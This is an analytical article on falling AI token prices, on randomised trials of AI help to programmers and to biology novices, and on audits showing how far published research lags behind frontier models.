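Other studies track the price per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. That is roughly a 19-fold fall per year, but for a level of performance that was already low when the period began. Ramp's figure is for what businesses paid, whichever models they chose. It fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, a rate of about 3-fold per year. Part of that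 fall came from customers moving to weaker models, and measuring from a peak makes it look faster. It is still much slower than the other estimates, because most businesses don't switch models every time a cheaper one appears, and many of those that do switch choose a better model.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap result, either. If a customer can recognise failures and simply try again, then:

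cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Each completed task costs $1.11 on average. A second model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 300,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 45% of the time, so each completed task costs $1.33. The second model costs one-fifth as much per token but 20% more per completed task, not counting the cost of checking the failures.

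AISI's cost figures show that the difference can go either way. The first price column covers a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network, and the second covers short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time.

| Closed model and open-weight model | Cost of 100 million tokens | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times) | $15.17 and $6.12 (2.5 times) |
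| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times) |

GLM-5.2's price advantage is larger per task than per token, so it probably needed fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. V4-Pro's is smaller per task, so it probably needed more tokens than Opus 4.5, though at these prices the extra tokens hardly matter. The comparison favours the open models in one respect by leaving out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed.

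### If you tested one tier on one date

A company that tested only GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 and found that it couldn't do some job would have learned little about the more capable Sol, which was on sale the same day, because Luna was then at the level the frontier had reached in February. Academic researchers often test only a cheaper model too, as a later section shows. Testing the most capable tier first is usually more informative. If it fails, the cheaper ones will probably fail too, and if it succeeds, the company can look for the cheapest setting that also succeeds.

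A job that works but costs too much is worth testing again soon. If it costs $1 today, the yearly price declines of 5-fold, 13-fold and 75-fold imply a price of 45, 28 or 12 cents in six months. The buyer has to be free to switch to benefit. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* questions why customers would stay loyal to one provider when prices fall this fast. The buyer also has to check the cheaper model on her own tasks, since two models with the same index score can perform differently on a given job.

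A cheaper model that catches up with the best models won't help with tasks the best models fail. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including the top two on the ECI (Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra), attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A regulator has to worry about models that are dangerously capable as well as models that fail. If a closed model is dangerously good at hacking, its developer can monitor users, block requests and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that users had not yet received.

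AISI describes the lag as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare. A regulator who plans around the average lag may have less time than expected, because open models improve in jumps. Kimi K3 scored 5.3 points higher than GLM-5.2 had a month earlier, a gain that would take about four and a half months at the frontier's usual rate. An assessment that accepts a closed model because its developer controls access should therefore be reviewed after about four months, the short end of AISI's range, or sooner if a strong open-weight model comes out.

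## Two randomised trials whose AI tools were soon replaced

Few randomised trials could keep up with a four-month review. In these trials, chance decides when people use the AI tool and when they work without it, so any systematic difference in results should come from the tool. This is the most reliable way to find out whether a tool makes people faster or better at something. But the Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that a trial can take two years or longer, by which time the model may no longer be available. The two trials below were much quicker, but by the time their results came out, newer models had still overtaken the ones they tested.

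### Experienced programmers in early 2025

METR ran the first trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe. Sixteen programmers took part, for $150 an hour. Each was a regular contributor to a large open-source project and had worked on it for five years on average. For every task, the procedure was the same:

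1. The programmer chose a real piece of work from her own project, such as a bug to fix.
2. She predicted how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip allowed or forbade AI for that task.
4. She did the work, usually recording her screen, and reported the time, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

Because the developer defined the task before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or code submissions, which can go up without anyone getting more done.

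When the coin flip allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

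METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that it gave them little help. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and had unwritten conventions that the AI didn't follow. Finally, the AI was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

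Most of these reasons wouldn't apply to a beginner or a new project. Becker and colleagues also warned that future models might speed up the same people on the same work. The table shows how many models came out before the paper, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

| Date (2025) | Trial | Model release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Starts this month | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 |
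| Late March | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| 16 April | | o3 | 147.1 |
| 22 May | | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 |
| June | Ends | | |
| 10 July | METR publishes the results | | |
| 7 August | | GPT-5 | 150.0 |

METR published its results four and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, which is very quick for a trial. By then the model was already 5 index points behind the best one, and four weeks later it was 8 points behind.

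### A repeat that many programmers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
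| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up by itself. The evidence for a change since the first trial is somewhat stronger. On a logarithmic scale, the returning programmers' result is about 2.3 standard errors from the original one, if the two estimates are independent. But six of the original programmers are missing from the second group, and nobody knows how they would have done.

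METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because the programmers who liked AI most were the least willing to work without it. More of them refused to join a study that would forbid AI for half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

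For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If she holds back three of those four from the study, AI saves only 7% on the seven tasks she submits. Fair coin flips can't correct this, because they only divide up the tasks she submits.

The bias grows as the tools improve, because programmers give up more to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Some programmers left tasks unfinished when they were assigned by coin flip to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard to tell how long each had taken.

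METR concludes that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its raw figures probably understate the gain. It bases this partly on conversations with participants. In a progress report, METR calls this kind of trial "now unreliable".

The second trial also measured a changing set of tools. GPT-5 came out in the month the trial started, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that four leading companies released major models within 25 days that November and December.

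### Novices in a laboratory

The second experiment tested whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be misused. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

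Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used can't reproduce on its own, which made it safer to study. The participants had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, also gives the success rates for single tasks:

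| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences in the four main tasks was statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells came close. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

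After seeing the data, they therefore combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both moderate harm and large benefit, though the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of 22 steps.

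The paper came out six months after the last session:

| Date | Trial | Model release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | | o3 | 147.1 |
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 |
| 26 June 2025 | Starts with these and other models | | |
| 7 August 2025 | Adds GPT-5 at session 28 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 18 August 2025 | Adds Claude Opus 4.1 at session 35 | | |
| 22 August 2025 | Ends | | |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 |
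| November 2025 | | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 156.2 (Codex) |
| 18 February 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish | | |

By then, o3 was ten months old. GPT-5 was six months old, and participants had been able to use it only for the last 12 sessions.

In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list adding models in the middle of a trial among the threats to a causal conclusion, and recommend fixing the version in advance. Hong and colleagues measured the effect of access to the best models available that summer, which is closer to how people use AI, but nobody can work out from the result how much GPT-5 contributed.

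### What the laboratory trial implies for 2026 models

The reasons participants failed are more useful here than the completion rates. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could plausibly avoid these errors, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology software that already makes fewer of them.

Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, so they didn't use the models' ability to analyse pictures of their cells. A stronger model won't help with that unless people learn to use it differently.

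The upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of AI training. It sets no limit for 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Results also differ between laboratory work and computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet.

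Newer trials have not filled the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but it also reports that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, so the evidence for such a firm conclusion is weak. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research up to mid-November 2026, includes no third trial with programmers.

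### What went out of date

In both trials, the size of the effect went out of date first, because it depends directly on the tools. METR's design also became outdated, because it worked in early 2025 only while experienced programmers were still willing to do half their work without AI, and within a year many weren't. The laboratory design should last longer because the organisers choose the tasks and control the computers, so participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI.

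The laboratory trial also found that about 7% of novices with only the internet completed the core tasks, a rate experts had disagreed widely about. This figure doesn't depend on any AI model, so a later trial can use it as a baseline, with some caution because the internet changes too.

Both trials are evidence against relying on what people say about AI's help. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That could be a large exaggeration, but subtracting the programmers' error would not reliably correct it. METR knows of only one study that compared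 felt and measured gains for the same people. That study is its own first trial, so the 40-point error was measured with the same old tools as the slowdown.

Benchmarks were a poor guide to both results. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet novices who could use it were no more likely to finish the core tasks. Forecasters had expected AI to raise completion from 12% to 27%. In the programming trial, early tests suggested that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the central part of a solution but left out tests and documentation that the projects required. A higher benchmark score can therefore reflect a real improvement that still saves an expert little time. Neither trial can show how large the gap between benchmark scores and practical benefit is for current models.

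### Old results in the present tense

Both papers have a date in the title, "Early-2025" in one and "Mid-2025" in the other, but people tend to leave the dates out when they repeat the results. METR's summary of the programming trial includes the phrase "AI makes them slower", which Willison (2025) quoted in a post two days after publication. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blog post, describes the first result as having been everywhere, but its writer came across the February update only some time after it appeared.

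Readers who do know about the update have misreported it in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August, states that the second trial left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", when it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's wording may have contributed to the error, because "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread. Others cited the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects this, noting that METR considered the data too compromised to support that claim.

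The first trial is arguably still the best causal evidence on experienced programmers working on their own projects. Surveys depend on people's impressions, and measures of code output can rise without any gain in productivity. The second trial had more participants but lost much of randomisation's protection against bias. Discarding the first result because it is old would leave mostly weaker evidence.

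But the first trial is the best evidence about Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For a manager who wants to know in late 2026 whether AI slows her programmers down, the second trial is the better guide despite its flaws, because she is asking about other tools. Its main known biases probably make AI's benefit look smaller than it is, and its estimates still moved towards a speed-up. GPT-5.3 Codex, released shortly before the update, also scored 14 index points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a strong reason to doubt that the first trial's figure still holds, but nobody has a formula for converting index points into minutes saved.

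Writers can easily avoid this problem by giving the date of the AI tools. "In early 2025, AI tools slowed 16 experienced programmers by about 19%" will still be true in ten years. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise describes the laboratory trial as a result about "mid-2025 LLMs".

### What it costs to repeat a trial

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that researchers should run such trials about every six months and use benchmarks to check new models in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but later trials should be cheaper because the tasks and procedures already exist.

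He also suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they do as new models come out. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model is straightforward once participants are in place. They would also need to keep recruiting people to work without AI, because a comparison with last year's no-AI group would mix the new model's effect with changes in the internet and in the participants.

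Dividing the same participants among several models, however, would weaken each comparison, and Hong and colleagues' sample was already small. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 320 people per group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. Counting completed steps as well as finished projects would help, since many more people complete a step.

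The main cost of a trial with programmers is persuading them to work without AI. The first trial's tasks took about 490 hours, so at $150 an hour METR paid the programmers roughly $74,000. If the 800 tasks in the second trial also averaged two hours, paying $50 an hour instead of $150 saved about $160,000. The lower rate also made the data less reliable. Restoring the old rate may no longer be enough to persuade programmers to work without AI. METR expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same work without it takes relatively more effort.

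METR is considering several other designs, each with its own weakness:

- Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be less like their real work.
- Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the same problem, but even more people would refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.
- Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.
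- Records of people's sessions with coding agents require nobody to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts from its own staff, dividing the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with it. The time without AI is still a guess, and METR treats the result as an upper bound.

For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. The paper describes shared libraries of standard tasks, and testing systems that keep track of versions. Both would make it easier to repeat a trial with a new model and compare the results.

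Righetti's six-month schedule also assumes that a company can respond to a bad result by strengthening its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that after release, so it would need the result beforehand. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch.

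## How far published research lags behind the models in use

Most research on AI tools takes longer to appear than the two trials did. Three audits from 2026 measured the delay across many studies, and their estimates range from about three months to a year and a half. Much of that spread arises because researchers leave details out of their papers, such as the date of the test.

### A large audit in index points

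Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". They found 112,303 records. A DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts and admitted 18,574 papers, each of which tested at least one named model and reported a numerical result. For each paper with the necessary data, they calculated:

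gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

Using the best model in each paper can understate the gap, because the paper's main conclusion may concern a weaker model. In a sample labelled by human coders, the median gap was 12.6 points using the models the coders considered most important, compared with 9.8 points using the best models.

The median gap for all 12,668 papers with an ECI score was 10.45 points. At 15 points a year, the frontier takes about eight months to rise that far. The middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.1 and 16.7 points, and 17% tested the frontier model.

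The gap between the tested models and the frontier also grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the tested models improved at about two thirds of its pace. At that rate, published research fell about four months further behind each year.

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. Researchers test older models, test lower tiers (for example, GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available), and don't report their settings.

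The figure for lower tiers depends heavily on one release date and on the choice of index. A paper counts only if the same company had released a stronger model within 90 days of the tested one, so the gap is positive by definition. The median for the 4,014 papers that qualify is 12.63 points. In 2,588 of them, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which disqualifies those papers and lowers the median to 8.54 points. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median is zero.

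The evidence is clearer on model settings, which few papers report in full. Of 524 papers that had a readable full text and tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclose whether the mode was on. Among abstracts, only 2.2% do. Just 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) give every setting that applies to the model. The gap in index points doesn't capture differences in settings, because the ECI reflects each model's best settings.

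### What missing test dates do to the headline

The gap depends on the test date, and only 18.4% of full texts give one. The practice varies by field, from 28% in medicine to 5% in coding, and it hasn't improved over the years. For every other paper, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They repeated the analysis with other delays:

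| Time from test to publication | Median gap on the test date | In months, at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points | 12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 points | 8 |
| 365 days | 3.83 points | 3 |
| Stated test dates only (746 papers) | 3.52 points | 3 |

The 746 papers in the last row have an ECI score and state when the tests took place, so those dates did not have to be estimated. Their median gap is only a third of the headline figure.

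The 180-day assumption could explain much of the difference. It approximates the usual time from submission to publication, but researchers must also analyse their results and write the paper before submitting it. The delay for a journal article is therefore probably longer than 180 days, which would make the real gap smaller. If a year is typical, the headline gap falls to about the same level as the gap for papers with stated dates. The delay may be much shorter for preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review.

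Selection is the other likely explanation. Researchers who record the test date may also take more care to choose a recent model. They work in medicine more often than in coding, and more often test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers could separate the two explanations. If their median gap rose to about 10 points, the assumed dates would be responsible, and if it stayed near 3.5, selection would be.

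The first row of the table is the most useful to someone reading a new paper. It measures the gap on the day of publication, so it hardly depends on guesses about the test date. The median paper was almost 15 points, or about a year, behind the frontier when it appeared. It is unclear how much of that year came from the choice of model and how much from the time it took to publish. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that the rows do not divide the gap exactly between the two, partly because each row covers a slightly different set of papers.

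Missing version numbers also make the lag harder to measure. Of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and 2026, 995 count as tests of GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 207 of those name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others mention only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treat as a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023, although by 2025 ChatGPT ran on much better models. A rule that takes the date into account lowers the overall median gap only from 10.45 to 9.01 points, so the main finding holds. The largest gaps are less reliable, because many of the apparent GPT-3.5 papers from 2025 and 2026, which have a median gap of about 29 points, may have tested something newer.

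### Conclusions about "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether each abstract draws its conclusion about the tested model or about AI in general. DeepSeek put about 42% of abstracts in the general group. Compared with human coders, it caught about 76% of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. A simple correction for these errors gives:

true share = (0.42 − 0.05) ÷ (0.76 − 0.05) = 52%

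The more elaborate correction gives 52.5%, with an interval of 47% to 58%. Using only one of the two human coders as the standard gives 50% or 59%, depending on the coder, so "about half" is a fair summary.

The odds that an abstract contained a general conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication, while the range of models, tiers and settings on sale was growing. If half of the abstracts contained one in a given year, about 55% would the next year.

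Some broad conclusions are justified. A team that tests eight leading models from four companies has better grounds for writing about "LLMs" than a team that tests one free chatbot, but the audit puts both in the same group. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also counted papers that combine several problems. In four fields where one would expect a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, had shortcomings in their settings or in how they reported them, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the AI with a person. Requiring either the general conclusion or the missing comparison, rather than both, raises the share to 36.8%.

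### Medical research, measured in calendar time

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the age of the models studied rather than their capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026, and used fixed search patterns to find model names in the titles and abstracts. For the 5,775 records that named a model with a known release date, they calculated the evaluation lag, which is the time from the newest named model's release to the paper's publication.

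The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026. Some of this increase would have happened even if researchers hadn't changed their habits. If OpenAI never updates GPT-3.5 again, for example, every new study of it has a lag one quarter longer than a study published the quarter before.

To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues worked out what would have happened if researchers had kept choosing among model families (lines of models such as GPT-4 or Claude) in the same proportions as in 2023.

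| | Growth in lag per quarter | Mean lag in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model choices fixed at the 2023 mix | 0.753 quarters | 10.92 quarters |
| Actual model choices | 0.329 quarters | 6.08 quarters |

share of the drift offset = 1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753 = 56%

Researchers avoided 56% of the increase in lag by moving to newer model families, but the lag still grew. The 56% depends on a rather extreme comparison, because a single family received 72% of all mentions in early 2023. Using only the first quarter of 2023 as the starting point raises the figure to 65%.

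The lag for 2026 is probably too high, because the list of release dates ends in 2025. A study from spring 2026 that names Claude counts as two quarters behind, although Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that spring. The list also classes Kimi as discontinued since 2023, but Moonshot released two new versions in the first half of 2026. These omissions don't affect studies that name only GPT-3.5, which fall three months further behind each quarter.

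Another rule makes the measured lag too short. A study of GPT-4 is assigned the release date of the newest GPT-4 version available at publication, even if the researchers used the original. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed the oldest version instead, the lag grew by 0.673 quarters per quarter, twice as fast as under the newest-version rule.

Both audits found a widening lag using different measures and different collections of papers, which makes the direction of the trend more credible. They aren't fully independent, though, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues also count any mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. Both audits therefore make the lag look longest for recent papers that omit the version.

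### Do randomised trials choose old models?

The median randomised trial in the medical audit lagged by seven quarters, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Of the 58 trials with a measurable lag, 36 (62%) named only model families with no new version since 2023. The other 22 named a family that was still receiving updates, and their lag differed from that of other studies by only 0.02 quarters (interval −0.50 to 0.55).

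Twenty-two trials is a small sample, but the main problem is the rule for assigning dates, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Suppose one team tests the original GPT-4 from March 2023, another tests GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and both publish in July 2025. Their real lags are ten quarters and one quarter, but the rule gives both a lag of one quarter. Studies of the same family published in the same quarter always get the same lag, however long the research took. Half of the 22 trials name GPT-4, so the comparison could hardly have found a delay even if there was one.

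The 62% is uncertain too. Only half of the 58 trials specify a version or similar detail in the title or abstract, and a trial that mentions only "ChatGPT" is counted as a test of a discontinued model. If 15 of the 36 trials counted this way had used GPT-4 or something newer through ChatGPT, the share would fall to 36%.

A long lag can also result from slow research rather than a poor choice of model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say a randomised trial takes one to two years, or four to eight quarters, from design to publication. A team that chose the newest model at the design stage could therefore easily end up with the observed seven-quarter lag, and the model may have been discontinued by the time the results came out.

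The data suggest that medical trials tend to test older models, but they don't explain why. Clinical trial registers record start dates, so each trial's model could be compared with those on sale when the trial began. This would show how much of the lag came from researchers choosing older models.

### Forty papers and four kinds of claim

The third audit is much smaller. Iacono chose 40 empirical papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026 and identified the newest model in each. The median age of these models at publication was 281 days, or about nine months. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints.

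A recent preprint can still test an old model. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one tested model already had a successor from the same family. Only seven records gave an identifier precise enough to establish which version the researchers had used, and only three had clearly repeated some of the work with a newer model.

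These figures describe the 40 records and can't be extended to research in general. Iacono picked the records for variety, refined the rules as he went along and did all the coding himself. He wrote the paper in two days with extensive help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. He published the coding for every record, so others can check it.

His more useful contribution is a way to sort claims by how soon they need checking again:

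| Kind of claim | Example | How quickly it may go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | Accuracy, or "AI can't do this" | Quickly, after a major new model |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, speed, cost | Quickly, when the company changes the product |
| Patterns of error | Sensitivity to wording, overconfidence | Varies, since a pattern can persist while scores rise |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, working habits | Often slowly, though the model still matters |

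Iacono doesn't attach a number of months to these categories, and nobody has tested whether they predict which findings fail. The last category needs particular care, because METR's result for experienced programmers was about people but probably still changed direction within a year as the tools improved.

### Dated and false are different

The main objection to all three audits is that a paper about an old model may still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor agree, writing that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't repeat any of the studies with better models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change.

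The ECI equation shows roughly how much a gap of 10.45 points could matter. The table uses the slopes of two of Epoch's benchmarks, 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML.

| Score of the tested model | Expected frontier score, slope 0.21 | Expected frontier score, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 5% | 32% | 11% |

If scores on a medical task rose as they did on ARC-AGI, a model that was right half the time could be replaced by one that was right nine times out of ten, which might reverse a conclusion about whether the tool is useful. But a model that scored 5% would be replaced by one that still failed most of the time, so the conclusion that the AI isn't good enough for the task would still hold. Nobody knows how steeply scores rise with the index for most of the tasks in these papers, and some tasks may not follow it at all.

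Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether old models were causing many mistaken negative findings. If so, papers with negative conclusions should tend to use models further from the frontier. They found no sign of this. The gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. But the comparison mixes very different tasks, and the labels for positive and negative conclusions fell slightly short of the planned standard of accuracy. The result is weak evidence against a general bias, and it doesn't show whether any particular negative finding would hold with a newer model.

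A result that names its model and date stays true as it ages. A claim that omits them, such as "Language models answer 68% of the questions correctly," may become false when a better model comes out, or may already have been false when the researchers ran the test, even though their measurement is still correct.

Claims that AI can't do a task are less likely to hold up than claims that it can. One success shows that AI can do the task, and later models will usually be able to do it too, but one model's failure doesn't show that others will fail. Commercial products can be an exception, since a new version may refuse a request that the old one accepted.

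### Which part of the lag each remedy could reduce

Proposals for fixing the problem fall into two groups. Some help readers recognise the lag, and others would make it shorter.

| Remedy | What it could reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the exact model and settings | Unreported settings, unclear versions | Old models and lower tiers |
| Stating the test date | Guesswork about when the test took place | The lag itself |
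| Limiting conclusions to the tested models | Claims about AI as a class | The lag itself |
| Paying for access to the best models | Lower tiers and some older models | Delay before publication |
| Repeating tests on newer models | Age, including the delay before publication | The cost of each repeat |

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model version, its tier, the test date, reasoning effort, tools and prompts. Under their proposal, editors would reject without review any paper that failed to state the model version, whether the paper is about frontier AI or a particular tier, or whether reasoning was on. The pair estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences.

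The test date isn't one of the three, which is a strange omission given how much missing dates weaken Gringras and Salahshoor's own headline figure. A separate specification for the checklist would have editors reject papers that lack the version or the date, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. Any short list should include the date, because it takes only a few words to report and lets a reader who also has the model's name look up the gap without guessing.

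Existing checklists have had mixed success. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 97% gave the model version, 51% the date of the queries, and 6% whether the model could use the web. Authors therefore seem willing to report the obvious items, but editors may need to insist on the less familiar ones.

The medical audit looks more discouraging but measures something narrower. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that half of the randomised trials can't be linked to a specific model version, even though the reporting standard for AI trials already requires them to state it. But they searched only titles and abstracts, and many of those trials may give the version in the full text.

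Even perfect reporting wouldn't change which models researchers test. To change that, Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to the best models. This would help where researchers chose a weaker model to save money, but the audit can't show how often that happened. If slow publishing causes most of the gap at publication, posting preprints would help more than funding access.

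The only drawback of limiting a conclusion to the tested models is a less striking abstract. Iacono also recommends adding a short note at acceptance that lists the important models released since the test and the conclusions they might affect. Readers would then at least know what had changed during peer review.

Researchers can establish whether an old conclusion still holds only by repeating the study. Iacono suggests testing a newer model on a small set of cases chosen in advance, mainly those most likely to change the conclusion. With 30 cases, the standard error of a score near 50% is about nine percentage points, so a repeat this small could detect a large change but not a modest one. Because the cases aren't typical, researchers should compare the new model's score with the old model's score on the same cases, not with the original overall score.

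Repeating a study is cheap when it consists of questions that a program can score automatically, and expensive when it involves patients or students. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. Researchers also need to preserve the questions, prompts and scoring rules. Publishing all of them makes it easier for others to repeat the work but increases the risk of contamination. Keeping some questions private would reduce that risk.

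There is no evidence yet on whether any of these remedies shortens the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. If the gap has shrunk by then, they will still need a separate study to determine whether the checklist contributed.
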